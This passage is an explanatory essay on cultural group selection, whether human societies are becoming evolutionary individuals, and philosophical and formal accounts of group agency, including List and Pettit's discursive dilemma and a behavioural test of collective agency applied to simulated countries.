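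In the simulations, players lived in groups of 24, and 8 or 16 members of each group migrated every generation. Repeated meetings alone did not sustain cooperation, even when partners played 100 or 1,000 times. Players who gave a little more than they received spread at first. But they were vulnerable to players who answered small gifts with larger ones and large gifts with smaller ones, such as by returning 4 coins for 2 but 7 for 9. Players who always gave back less than they received then took over. Cooperation lasted only when the programmers excluded the players who raised small gifts and reduced large ones.

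This weakens the small-group theory as a complete explanation, but competition between groups did little better on its own. It produced cooperation only when migration was low, the richer group was very likely to win, and people migrated before they played the game. If they migrated afterwards, they took their gains with them, so a cooperative group might have little left when it competed.

Efferson and colleagues conclude that even good estimates of how often our ancestors fought, and how many died, would not be enough to measure how strong group selection was. We would also need to know who died and which groups fought each other, since wars between equally cooperative groups do little to spread cooperation. This conclusion bears directly on the New Guinea data.

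When the simulations combined repeated meetings with competition between groups, cooperation evolved under a much wider range of conditions, including high migration. Repeated meetings made generous responses worthwhile, and competition kept them from collapsing. Large differences between groups weren't necessary, since only 4 to 7% of the variation in strategies lay between groups. With repeated meetings alone, cooperation breaks down, so competition is part of the reason cooperation persists in the model. By Sober and Wilson's standard, cooperation there could count as a group adaptation.

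The simulated players became generous with members of their own group and stingy with outsiders. To see whether real people behave this way, Efferson and colleagues had members of two groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka, play the game. When the partner belonged to the player's own group, the odds of a larger opening gift were about six times as high, and the odds of a larger gift in response were about 4.7 times as high. Second players tended to give back more than they received from their own group and less than they received from the other group. The simulation that combines repeated meetings with competition between groups predicts this pattern, but neither mechanism reliably predicts it alone.

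The match is good evidence against theories that rely on only one of the two processes, provided that the players' habits have deep evolutionary roots. But the players might have learned these habits during their own lives, since they deal repeatedly with members of their own group and may know from experience that outsiders are less likely to return a favour. The simulations concern strategies that individuals inherit, so they do not show whether competition shaped any particular institution. Efferson and colleagues expect that cultural transmission would strengthen the effect by making groups more different from one another, but did not include it in their simulations.

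## Whether human groups are becoming evolutionary individuals

The cells of an animal descend from organisms that lived alone. Some researchers think human societies are going through a similar change, which biologists call an evolutionary transition in individuality, and are becoming individuals with people as their parts. This claim goes further than saying that competition between groups shaped some customs. A village can have one group adaptation, such as clearing its canal early, while its members compete over everything else. To become an evolutionary individual, the village would have to vary, reproduce and pass on its traits as a unit, so that selection acted almost entirely on villages rather than on villagers.

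### How cells became animals and bees became colonies

Nearly every animal starts life as a single fertilised egg, which limits competition between its cells. In a simple animal, one cell in ten might have a mutation that makes it multiply at the expense of the others. If the animal reproduced by shedding clumps of 100 cells, each clump would contain about ten mutants, and the mutants would increase in all of them. If each offspring grew from one cell instead, about one in ten would consist entirely of mutants and probably die young, and the rest would have none. Starting from one cell turns differences within bodies into differences between bodies, which selection can remove. Cancer cells normally die with their host, though the biologist David Queller lists an exception, a contagious facial cancer in Tasmanian devils.

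A honeybee colony doesn't grow from one cell, but its ancestors' colonies started in a similar way. According to *Multicellularity in animals*, insect colonies with sterile workers evolved only where one female founded the colony after mating with one male for life. A daughter was then as closely related, on average, to her mother's other offspring as to her own (0.5 in both cases). Raising a sibling therefore did as much to pass on her genes as raising her own offspring, so even a small advantage of working together favoured staying to help.

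Policing limits competition among the workers, but some conflict remains even in these colonies. Strassmann and Queller (2007), in *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms*, describe potential queens struggling to head the colony. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* places the most important threshold where some members' bodies commit them irreversibly to helping. Honeybee workers have passed it, since they cannot mate and start colonies of their own.

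Honeybee colonies themselves reproduce. The old queen flies off with thousands of workers to start a new colony, and one of her daughters takes over the old nest. A colony that does well leaves more colonies like itself, so selection can improve colonies the way it improves individual animals.

### Waring and Wood's argument

Timothy Waring, an economist, and Zachary Wood, an ecologist, proposed in 2021 that humans are in the middle of such a transition, and returned to the idea in the journal *BioScience* in 2025. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, argue roughly as follows:

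1. Culture adapts faster than genes, so people increasingly rely on culture to solve their problems.
2. Groups hold most cultural adaptations.
3. Culture makes groups more capable, and more capable groups produce better culture.
4. Individuality is therefore shifting from the person to the group.

According to the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, the transition of human groups into evolutionary individuals still has a long way to go. The article mentions societal "superorganisms" only as a possibility in the far future.

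To compare the speed of culture and genes, Waring and Wood use the breeder's equation, which estimates how fast selection changes a trait:

change per year = h² × S / G

Here S is how far the parents differ from the population average, h² is the share of that difference that their offspring inherit, and G is the length of a generation in years. For culture, the "parents" are the people whom learners copy, and G is the time between learning something and passing it on. Suppose people need to withstand colder winters. If the parents can bear temperatures 2 degrees lower than the average person can, and their offspring inherit half of this difference, each generation gains 1 degree. That is 0.05 degrees a year if the change is genetic and a generation lasts 20 years, but 1 degree a year if people copy each other's coats every winter.

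Caesarean sections are making people more dependent on hospitals. They save women who would otherwise die in childbirth, so selection no longer removes genes that make birth dangerous. Daughters born by caesarean are more likely to need one themselves.

Kim Sterelny's objections, which Nejad Kourki summarises, make the advantage less certain for other traits. People usually combine what they learn from many others with their own experience, so a child taught by ten adults may inherit little from the best of them. Waring and Wood accept that having many cultural parents can reduce S, but reply that learners choose successful people to copy and that teachers correct mistakes. Culture probably adapts faster in many areas of life, but it has not replaced genes, which Waring and Wood themselves say still have an overwhelmingly large role in shaping human traits.

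The claim that groups hold most cultural adaptations is less secure. Waring and Wood point out that a group can share the work of inventing something. Suppose that inventing a water pump takes a household 100 days and learning to build one takes 2. Fifty households working separately would need 5,000 days, but if one household invents the pump and teaches the rest, the village needs only 198. Yet each household may use its pump only for its own benefit, like the hunter with his kayak. A hospital is a better example of an adaptation held by a group, because running one takes many people. But patients and doctors could have built it for their own reasons, without any competition between towns.

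For individuality to shift to groups, many adaptations would have to exist because they helped groups compete. Waring and Wood admit that they don't know what fraction of cultural adaptations belong to groups. One of their stronger cases is the spread of agricultural states, which displaced other societies even though early farmers were less healthy. These states may have succeeded at their members' expense. But less healthy people can still have more children, and if early farmers did, farming would have favoured individuals too.

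There is some evidence that culture and groups strengthen each other. In Oceania, societies with larger populations had more complex technology. But Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, cites other work that found population size had no effect on past cultural change. He also traces the size of the largest state over 12,000 years. After the first city-states appeared in Mesopotamia, it grew from thousands of people to over a million in about 1,300 years. The Persian Empire passed 10 million about 2,500 years ago, and the largest states then stayed between 10 and 100 million for about 2,000 years. If the feedback between culture and groups were strong, growth should not have stalled for that long unless something else, such as the food supply, limited it.

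The rapid spread of culture between groups can even weaken the feedback. If one country develops a vaccine and its rivals adopt it within a year, everyone is healthier, but the country that developed it gains little advantage over its rivals.

Waring and Wood suggest tracking the shift in individuality by measuring how much of the variation in people's fitness lies between groups. They expect this share to approach 100% as the transition nears completion. But a high share would not be enough to show that groups are becoming individuals, because groups can differ in success without affecting their members' success, as the herds of deer did. People in one country may likewise do better partly because healthy people move there.

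We could correct for this by tracking how migrants' prospects change. Waring asks whether your genes or the country where you live matters more for how your life turns out. For many migrants the country clearly matters a great deal, but this shows only that people depend on their societies.

### Why dependence on a group is not enough

Carmel presents detailed evidence of this dependence. He estimates that hunter-gatherer bands of 25 to 40 people had two to four distinct roles. The first city-states had more than ten occupations, the Roman Empire had several hundred, and a current American government list includes 5,412. As people specialised, they lost the ability to leave and start a self-sufficient society. Carmel calls this inseparability and thinks it has been nearly complete since the first cities. He infers that once a person's fate depends completely on their society, selection on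 individuals weakens and selection acts mainly on the society.

Depending on one another does not by itself end selection on individuals, because people who need the same society can still differ in biological or cultural success. Two surgeons in the same city both depend on farmers, power stations and drug companies, but one may have four children while the other has none, and one may train dozens of students while the other trains nobody. Selection on individuals would stop only if something gave them the same expected success, as policing nearly does for honeybee workers.

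Many people also depend on several societies at once. The surgeons may use drugs from one country and machines from another. Carmel suggests that we could view the whole world economy as a single society. This would solve the problem but create a worse one, because a world society with no rivals could not evolve through selection between societies.

People also still have their own children. In animals and insect colonies, the first division of labour is between members that reproduce and members that don't. Carmel acknowledges that no human society has developed such a division, even among a billion people. He relies on the biologist Eva Jablonka's argument that societies can evolve through changes in behaviour, without some members having to give up reproduction. Waring and Wood expect groups to gain control over their members' reproduction through fertility clinics, laws and norms about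 family size, and think this will eventually lead to groups themselves reproducing. But controlling members' reproduction is different from reproducing as a group. When a clinic helps a couple have a child, the country does not gain a descendant.

Another difference is that a liver cell belongs to one body for life, while a nurse can belong to a hospital, a union, a church and a nation, and can leave any of them. The biologist Eörs Szathmáry concludes that human groups are too short-lived for a purely biological transition. Waring and Wood reply that groups can stay culturally distinct while their members mix genetically. That is a good answer if newcomers adopt local customs, but it doesn't address people who belong to several groups at once. If the nurse's union calls a strike that harms the hospital, she cannot serve both, and no single group's success determines her own.

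Nejad Kourki thinks the most serious objection is that societies do not reproduce. He builds on Daniel McShea's distinction between three ways one thing can do better than another under selection: lasting longer, growing larger or producing more offspring. McShea thinks that only reproduction leads to complex adaptations, and that societies mostly grow.

Sterelny remarks that a large tree isn't fitter merely because it has more cells. Similarly, a village that grows from 100 households to 1,000 still has one assembly and one set of canal rules. If it instead founds nine new villages of 100 households, each village can change the rules in its own way. Selection can then act on ten versions of the rules, and the village with the best version can found more villages.

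Carmel's own evidence strengthens this objection, because societies probably became less able to reproduce as people became more dependent on them. An animal can produce offspring even though its cells cannot live alone. In human societies, however, specialisation makes it harder for a small party to leave with all the skills that a new society needs. Carmel thinks early farmers could still do this, and gives the Polynesian settlement of Easter Island as a rare known example. He thinks such events became much less common after the first cities. He does not count the Greek colonies around the Mediterranean, because they kept up relations with their parent cities.

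The objection is weaker for small groups, such as the villages in the valley that sent out settlers after winning a war. McShea also calls his judgement impressionistic because he lacks data comparing how often societies reproduce with how often the organisms that went through known transitions did.

Dinah Davison and Richard Michod avoid the problem by suggesting that the new individual might be a set of traditions, such as all the skills needed to hunt large game, rather than a society. Nejad Kourki replies that traditions are more like the traits of an individual than like individuals. Even if Davison and Michod are right, that wouldn't show that societies are becoming individuals.

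### A stalled transition or a different kind of group

In *Are We Stalled Part Way Through a Major Evolutionary Transition*, the evolutionary biologist Stephen Stearns (2007) suggested that humans may have begun such a transition and become stuck partway. Waring and Wood report two of his reasons. Migration weakens genetic selection between groups by reducing the genetic differences between them, and trade weakens it by making groups depend on one another. Carmel reports a third reason, that people develop divided loyalties as groups become larger and more interdependent.

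Cultural differences can survive migration, so Stearns's point about genes does not rule out a transition driven by culture. Trade is a stronger objection, because a country that sells most of its grain to its neighbour will suffer if the neighbour collapses, and so has less to gain from outcompeting that neighbour. Trade has also grown along with specialisation, so specialisation ties people to other societies as well as their own.

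The word "stalled" suggests that a group whose members cooperate extensively is on its way to becoming an organism. Queller and Joan Strassmann avoid this assumption in *Beyond society* (2009) by placing cooperation and conflict on separate scales:

| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Much cooperation** | Organisms | Societies |
| **Little cooperation** | Simple groups | Competitors |

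They class honeybee colonies as organisms but exclude cities, which need a great deal of cooperation to keep running but contain too much conflict. They also find that organisms don't have to grow from a single cell, consist of close relatives or divide their members into those that reproduce and those that don't. Human societies could therefore lack all these features and still be organisms if they had little enough conflict.

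Carmel's evidence leaves out internal conflict. Size, specialisation and inseparability all concern cooperation, so a society could increase in all three and have as much conflict as before. Carmel does make two predictions that bear on conflict: that societies will exert more control over their members, and that they will win a growing share of disputes with them. Nejad Kourki doubts that control has to increase, citing David Graeber and David Wengrow's evidence that some of the earliest cities managed without much control from the top. Control can also exist alongside severe conflict. A ruler who jails his critics and takes their land has tight control over his subjects but does not share their interests.

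On Queller and Strassmann's scales, human societies may have become much more cooperative without moving any closer to being organisms. If so, they would be stable as societies, with no unfinished transition to explain.

### When the environment makes groups reproduce

Groups may also depend on their environment to become individuals. It's hard to see how selection could give groups the ability to reproduce if it can only act on groups that already reproduce. According to the ecological scaffolding hypothesis, this problem can be solved if the environment makes groups reproduce before they have any means of doing so themselves.

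*Individuality Through Ecology* explains the idea with cells that live on separate patches of food and die when their patch runs out. Occasionally, some cells disperse and settle in empty patches. Suppose that fast-growing cells use up their patch in five days, slow-growing cells take fifteen, and dispersal happens on day ten. Fast growers would outcompete slow growers in a shared patch, but in a patch of their own they are dead by day ten and leave no descendants. The patches act like parents with offspring, although the cells have done nothing to form a group.

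A scaffolded group may fall apart when conditions change. *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations to study when a trait that evolved under scaffolding will last. Each simulated cell repeatedly uses up a unit of food and then either divides or leaves to look for an empty patch. In the first version of the model, cells divide or leave with a fixed probability, whatever the other cells are doing. The best probability depends on how much food a patch contains. When the size of the patches changes, the cells evolve towards the new best probability, and they evolve back when the original size is restored.

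In the second version, cells can sense whether they are alone. The best strategy is to divide when alone and leave otherwise, because this wastes no food. In patches with 100 units of food, the cells do not evolve this strategy, because partly coordinated cells do worse than uncoordinated ones. In patches with 20 units, they become fully coordinated. If the patches return to 100 units after the cells have passed the partly coordinated stage, the cells stay coordinated. If the patches return any earlier, the cells may lose the coordination they had.

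When the model includes patches of many sizes, coordination evolves in the small ones. Coordinated cells then spread to the large patches and displace the cells there, so favourable conditions don't need to be permanent or common.

This result would be hard to extend to human societies. Doulcier and colleagues change the size of the patches but never remove them, so they do not show that groups would keep reproducing without any outside structure. The lasting effect also tends to disappear when patches contain many cells at once, and even the larger groups they studied averaged at most about four cells. People constantly move into places where others already live, whereas cells in the model can settle only in empty patches. Doulcier and colleagues say that allowing cells into occupied patches could make lasting coordination harder to achieve.

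*Scaffolding individuality* describes the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat's distinction between groups that are full Darwinian individuals and groups that are merely like them. A group is a full Darwinian individual only if it has some internal mechanism, such as policing and a way of marking its boundary.

A chain of small, remote islands could provide scaffolding for people. Suppose each island has enough large trees to build canoes, which people use to settle empty islands. Islanders who fell all their trees can't send anyone out, and they eventually starve. Islands with a rule against felling young trees send out settlers, who take the rule with them. After many generations nearly every island has the rule, and it is a group adaptation because it spread by helping settlements survive and found new ones.

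Then steamships begin to visit, bringing timber and taking people wherever they want to go. If islanders obeyed the rule only because they feared running out of wood, they will probably drop it. If they punish anyone who fells a young tree, and anyone who ignores the offense, the rule may last for a long time. The islanders would then still have their group adaptation, but their settlements would no longer reproduce, because people now move between islands one family at a time and nobody founds new settlements.

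## What makes a group an agent

Calling a group an agent goes further than saying it has a group adaptation. Islanders could protect their young trees for centuries without ever meeting to discuss it. Their settlement would have a group adaptation, but it would be odd to say that the settlement wanted to save its trees. Biologists and philosophers also mean different things by a group agent, and a group can be an agent in one sense but not the other. Biologists usually mean that the group's traits evolved to serve a single goal. Philosophers who write about companies and governments usually mean that the group forms judgements, has aims, and acts on both.

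### Agency as unity of purpose

Biologists often talk about animals as if they had plans. For example, a biologist might say that worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs because they want the colony to raise the queen's offspring instead. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that a bee doesn't literally want this, because its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid. The biologist is using "want" as shorthand for the evolutionary function of eating the eggs.

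Okasha argues that the shorthand adds something to the biologists' word "function", because functions belong to traits, while goals belong to whole animals. A meerkat's alarm call has a function, but only the meerkat can see danger and want to warn its companions. So anyone who attributes a goal to an animal assumes that its traits work together. Okasha calls this unity of purpose. An animal has it if its traits evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, normally the animal's own fitness.

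He models the idea on human agency, where unity has two components. A person's goals should fit together, or at least not clearly conflict, and her actions should tend to further them. Nobody meets this standard perfectly, but if someone falls too far short of it, we can no longer say what she is trying to do. Okasha shows with three examples how the same thing can happen in animals:

- Some male fruit flies carry a version of the X chromosome that destroys sperm carrying a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer sperm than others. Their courtship serves their own reproduction, but the loss of sperm serves only the X chromosome.
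- An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The ant looks for food for its own benefit and climbs for the fluke's.
- Imagine a gene that makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that lack it. The gene could spread, although killing pups works against the mouse's goal of leaving surviving offspring.

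In the first two cases the animal seems to have conflicting goals, and in the third its behaviour defeats one of its goals. A biologist who treated any of these animals as a unified agent would misunderstand what it was doing.

Such cases are exceptions because organisms have evolved ways, such as programmed cell death, to suppress conflict among their parts, so each organism's traits mostly help one another.

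### Treating something as an agent and its being one

The claim that it is useful to treat an organism as if it were an agent differs from the claim that it is one. *Concepts of agency in biology (Okasha, 2023)*, an online summary of one of Okasha's later papers, calls the first a heuristic and the second a thesis. Someone can accept the heuristic without taking a position on the thesis. *Biological agency* criticizes the thesis outright, arguing that it is unsound to think of agency as something that natural selection and bodily mechanisms can't explain, and that current biology doesn't support the idea.

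Hunting spiders of the genus *Portia* show why the difference matters. A *Portia* spider often takes a long detour to reach its prey, losing sight of it on the way, and seems to study the ground before it sets off. Experiments have shown that the spider follows a simple rule, turning according to whether it can see horizontal lines, even though it appears to plan its route. Okasha concludes that explaining the spider's behaviour by beliefs and desires would be wrong and would also make the behaviour harder to understand.

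The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks there is no sharp line between having goals and behaving as if one had them, and that we should only ask whether it is useful to describe something as having goals. Okasha thinks Dennett may be right that there is no sharp line, but adds that a distinction with borderline cases can still have clear cases on either side. He also observes that if something behaved in every respect as if it had goals, no experiment could show that it lacked them.

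Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, judges the concept of an agent only by its usefulness. Scientists also use perfectly straight lines and infinitely distant light sources, which don't exist, because models that contain them make good predictions. According to Gardner, biologists need the concept to talk about the best form of a trait, because a trait can only be best for an agent with a goal. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, replies that a way of thinking may be common among scientists without being useful, so Okasha is right to ask when it helps and when it misleads.

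### Why groups rarely have unity of purpose

In his review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Robert A. Wilson reports that Okasha counts groups as agents only when they closely resemble superorganisms. In most groups, members' selfish interests pull the group's traits in different directions. In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees that Okasha uses as an example, far more larvae develop into queens than the colony needs, because a larva may gain from becoming a queen even when the colony would do better with another worker. The workers kill most of the surplus queens, which we can explain by what is good for the colony, but we can't explain the surplus itself that way.

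Gardner reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. As in his earlier work on the group as a maximising agent, he says we can treat a group as an agent only if selection within it is absent or negligible. But he disagrees with Okasha about clones with no social behaviour, such as the aphids that Okasha treats as just a collection of adapted individuals. Gardner says that what is best for each clone is also best for the group, so describing the group as an agent or as a collection of individuals leads to the same predictions, and both descriptions are equally valid.

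A village is much less unified than a honeybee colony or a group of clones, because customs such as early canal clearing and blue hats spread for unrelated reasons. One group adaptation therefore doesn't make the village an agent in Okasha's sense, just as courtship doesn't make the fruit fly a fully unified agent.

Robert Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees. Genes conflict to some extent in many species, so few organisms would satisfy the condition if it allowed no conflict. Okasha allows some, but then it is unclear how much conflict should make us stop treating an organism as an agent and consider its genes instead. Wilson adds that we regard people as agents despite a great deal of disunity. He is right that the condition sets no clear threshold, but villages fall far short of any threshold we might choose, because they have no equivalent of the mechanisms that limit conflict among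 an animal's genes.

### Groups that form judgements and act on them

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have a different kind of agency in mind. In their book *Group Agency* (2011), they first say what any agent needs and then argue that some groups have it. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets out their three conditions:

1. An agent has representational states, such as beliefs, which depict how things are.
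2. It has motivational states, such as desires or preferences, which specify how it would like things to be.
3. It can process these states and act on them.

List and Pettit regard the conditions as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. They think companies, trade unions, governments, political parties, churches and universities can meet them.

On this functional account, a state counts as a belief because of what it does, not what it is made of. Suppose a company's board records in its minutes that a new heater is safe. The company then prints this on the box, tells the regulator, and buys insurance at the rate for safe products. If tests show that the heater catches fire, the board withdraws the statement and the company stops selling the heater. The recorded statement does for the company roughly what a belief does for a person, even if some staff have never heard of it and others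 disagree.

Like the village assembly that never had a rival, a company founded last week could meet all three conditions even though competition has not yet shaped any of its practices.

### When majorities contradict one another

To act sensibly on its judgements, a group has to keep them consistent. Majority voting can't guarantee this, even if each member's judgements are consistent. Suppose three managers decide by majority whether their company will launch a product. All three agree that it should launch if and only if the product is safe and the market is ready.

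| | Is the product safe? | Is the market ready? | Should we launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each manager's answers are consistent, but the company now contradicts itself. It holds that the product is safe, that the market is ready, that it should launch if both are true, and that it should not launch.

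Legal scholars noticed the problem first. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* discusses an example from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager in which three judges decide whether to grant a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant was forced to confess. One judge finds only that the evidence was inadmissible, another finds only that the confession was forced, and the third finds neither. Two judges therefore favour a retrial, but a majority rejects each ground for it. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma, and it can arise in any group that has to answer connected questions.

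In 2002 List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem. They showed that no procedure can meet four demands at once:

1. It works for every combination of consistent individual views.
2. It gives all members equal weight.
3. It settles every question in the same way, looking only at what members think about that question.
4. It always produces a complete and consistent set of answers.

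The first three demands are for different kinds of responsiveness to the group's members, and the fourth is for rationality.

### What each way out costs

The managers could vote only on the two conditions and launch if each gets a majority. Under this premise-based procedure, the company launches and can give reasons that support its decision. But two of the three managers think launching is a mistake, and the procedure doesn't count their view on that question.

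Alternatively, they could vote only on the launch. Under this conclusion-based procedure the company doesn't launch, as most managers wish. It avoids contradictory judgements because it makes no judgement on safety or the market. That may be good enough for a single decision. But if an insurer asks next month whether the product is safe, the company has no answer, and if the managers vote on safety then, they are again voting on separate questions, which can produce contradictory judgements.

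They could also put Ana in charge. Her views are consistent, so the company's will be too, but Ben and Chloe lose their influence. This also makes the company less interesting as an agent. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people form a group agent when they authorise someone to speak and act for them all. Pettit calls this a "redundant realism", because we can say everything about such a group by talking about individuals. If Ana decides everything, "the company thinks the product is safe" just means that Ana thinks so and the others have agreed to go along with her.

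A larger board could require more than two thirds of its members to support any judgement, which means at least nine on a board of twelve. The board could then never accept together that the product is safe, that the market is ready and that it should not launch. To do so, it would need at most three members to reject each statement, so at least three would have to accept all of them, which no consistent person who agrees with the launch rule can do. However, the board will often fail to reach a judgement. If its members were divided in the same proportions as Ana, Ben and Chloe, each statement would get only eight votes, and the board would have no view on any of them.

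The managers could also let earlier decisions bind later ones. If they decide in January that the product is safe and in February that the market is ready, they have to launch in March. But if they vote against the launch in January and agree in February that the product is safe, they have to conclude in March that the market isn't ready, although two of them think it is. The company stays consistent, but what it believes depends on the order in which the questions came up.

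Finally, they could talk until their views no longer produce a contradiction. For instance, Ben might persuade Ana that the market isn't ready. Nobody has to be overruled, but discussion may not bring them closer to agreement, so the company also needs a fallback procedure.

List and Pettit conclude that a group that stays consistent over time must sometimes hold a judgement that most of its members reject, as the company does when it launches because it accepted both conditions. So we can't learn a group's judgement on a question just by counting its members' judgements on it. In this limited sense, the group has a mind of its own. Its judgements still depend entirely on its members, since anyone who knew how they had voted on both conditions could work out that the company would launch.

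Some critics think that even this limited claim goes too far, because members can vote strategically. Suppose the managers vote on the two conditions, and Ben wants to stop the launch. He believes that the product is safe but votes that it isn't. Only Ana then votes that it is safe, so the company doesn't launch. The company also now officially believes that its product is dangerous, although two of its three managers think it is safe, and it might spend a fortune fixing a fault that doesn't exist.

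This makes little sense as the belief of a single agent, because no evidence of a fault convinced most of the company's managers. It makes sense once we know what Ben wanted. The critics infer that we explain groups better by talking about their members. Their objection is strong when members care more about a particular decision than about the group's stated beliefs. It is weaker when members have no stake in the outcome, or when they must justify their votes to people who would notice a lie. Whether a company is an agent in List and Pettit's sense may therefore depend on its members' incentives as well as its voting rules.

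### A test of how the group responds

List and Pettit's conditions are hard to check from outside. Minutes may not reflect what a company acts on, and many groups keep none. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a test based only on behaviour. They call a group a collective agent if we can predict what it does by modelling it as one rational agent with one goal. They developed the test mainly to identify when several AI systems together form an agent that nobody intended to build, but it applies to any group.

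Jørgensen and colleagues begin with individual agents. A decision-maker is an agent, relative to some goal, if it responds rationally to that goal in every situation. In most of their examples, this means choosing whatever gives the best expected result given what everyone else is doing, which game theorists call a best response. This definition alone is much too broad. Even a stone is an agent relative to a goal that every outcome satisfies equally well, since whatever it does is then a best response. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in at least some situations.

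To test a group, they compare two models. The detailed model contains every member, while the simple model replaces the members with one agent. A translation connects the two, so that any change to the members, such as a new tax, corresponds to some change in the single agent's situation or goal. The simple model is valid if it doesn't matter when we translate:

translated outcome of changing the detailed model = outcome of making the translated change in the simple model

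This condition is demanding because it must hold for every change under consideration. A model that correctly describes what a company does today fails the condition if it wrongly predicts how the company would respond to a tax.

Their first example is a common design for machine learning systems, in which one part (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get a high prediction and the critic tries to predict accurately, so neither is trying to get the reward itself. Similarly, suppose a firm's buyer earns a bonus for choosing the stock with the highest sales forecast, and its analyst earns one for accurate forecasts. If customers switch from coats to umbrellas, the analyst's forecasts change and the buyer orders umbrellas. The firm responds just as a single agent trying to sell as much as possible would, although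 neither employee has that aim. Jørgensen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a simple version of the machine learning system.

Conversely, members may share a goal without forming a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example with the same structure as the canal. Two players each choose between two options. Each gets 2 if both choose the second option, 1 if both choose the first, and 0 if they choose differently. A single agent choosing for both would always take the second option. But if both players have settled on the first, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. The single-agent model fails because it rules out this outcome.

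The result depends on how the players reason. If each assumes the other will adapt, both choose the second option and the pair passes the test. Similarly, a village where everyone wants a good harvest might get stuck with late clearing if each household only reacts to its neighbours, but might behave like one agent if households could count on others to follow their lead.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that if no member of a group would ever adopt a different way of behaving, whatever changed around them, the group can't respond to change either and so can't be a non-trivial agent. This assumes that the simple model preserves all the information the group acts on. For example, if every household clears the canal on the same date each year and would do so even if the climate changed, the village isn't a non-trivial agent with respect to its canal, though the custom may still be a group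 adaptation.

### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

The canal and the two employees are all-or-nothing cases. To measure how closely a group resembles one agent, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's satisfaction depends on her own country's pollution, q, and on the world total, Q:

satisfaction = aq − bq² − dQ²

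The number *a* measures how much a citizen values what her country gains from polluting, *b* makes these gains level off, and *d* measures how much she suffers from pollution everywhere. These numbers vary from citizen to citizen. In the detailed model, the citizens' votes determine what each country does, and the outcome is an equilibrium in which no citizen can do better by voting differently.

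The simple model has only five agents. Each country has a single satisfaction formula of the same form, with its own numbers A, B and D, and chooses the level that suits it best given what the others do:

q = A/(2B) − (D/B) × Q

Suppose there are just two countries, each with A = 10, B = 1 and D = 0.5. Both pollute 2.5, for a total of 5. If a tax in the first country lowers its A to 8, its pollution falls to 1.75. The second country's pollution rises to 2.75, because an extra unit does less harm when the total is lower. A good single-agent model has to predict both changes.

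In the simulation, Jørgensen and colleagues lowered a by varying amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of such changes to work out what each set did to the countries' formulas, then tested the predictions on 500 new sets. For comparison, they used a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels from before any change. They tried three ways of voting:

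- Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, citizens report their preferences, and payments between them make it worthwhile to be honest. The country then chooses the level that gives its citizens the greatest total satisfaction.
- Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote.
- Under random dictatorship, the country picks one citizen at random and does what that citizen wants.

| Voting rule | Error of the single-agent model | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
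|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

The first result was almost certain in advance, because adding up many formulas of this form gives another formula of the same form. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, each country is therefore exactly one agent. The remaining 5% of the error comes from the neural network's imperfect estimates. This case mainly shows that the method works when the right answer is known.

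Median voting is more informative, because the median vote need not behave like one agent's choice. The single-agent model still removes most of the error. But the simulated citizens have fairly similar preferences, all drawn from the same narrow ranges, so the median citizen resembles the average one. A country divided into two hostile camps might be much harder to model, because a small change in the size of the camps could shift the median vote a long way.

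Under the random dictator rule, each country does exactly what one rational person wants on any given draw, so it behaves like a perfect agent. The model fails because the person in charge may change unpredictably at the next draw, which is also why the baseline's error is so much larger than under the other rules. A country with the same dictator every time would easily pass the test, but Pettit considers such a group redundant as an agent, because we could describe everything it does by talking about the dictator. The test therefore detects whether a group has a stable goal, but not whether more than one of its members shares that goal.

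### What the behavioural test leaves out

Jørgensen and colleagues call their approach a "black box" one, and say that agency may involve more than rational, goal-driven behaviour. A group can pass their test without having anything that plays the role of a belief, and without its members sharing intentions or even knowing that they belong to a group. For example, a company that votes only on whether to launch its products could pass, because its launches might respond to market changes just as one manager's would, even though the company would have no view on whether any of those products was safe.

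A group's score also depends on which changes the researchers try. The *Portia* spider looked like a planner until someone moved the horizontal lines. In the simulation, Jørgensen and colleagues changed only how much citizens valued their own country's pollution. They didn't change how much citizens suffered from the world total or give them false information about it. A country that looks like one agent when its government introduces a tax might not look like one during a panic or a civil war. The results are also percentages, so somebody still has to decide how much error is too much. In this respect the test is no more precise than Okasha's condition or Gardner's "negligible" selection.

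The models describe groups already in equilibrium, so they leave out how long groups take to get there. A government that responds to a tax within a month could get the same score as one that takes thirty years. Some groups never reach equilibrium, because each member keeps reacting to the others' latest move.

The test also does not show where a group's goal came from. Politicians may have designed a country's voting rule, conquerors may have imposed it, or it may have spread because countries that had it outcompeted the rest. The rule would make the country equally predictable in all three cases.

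## Whether competition between groups produces collective agents

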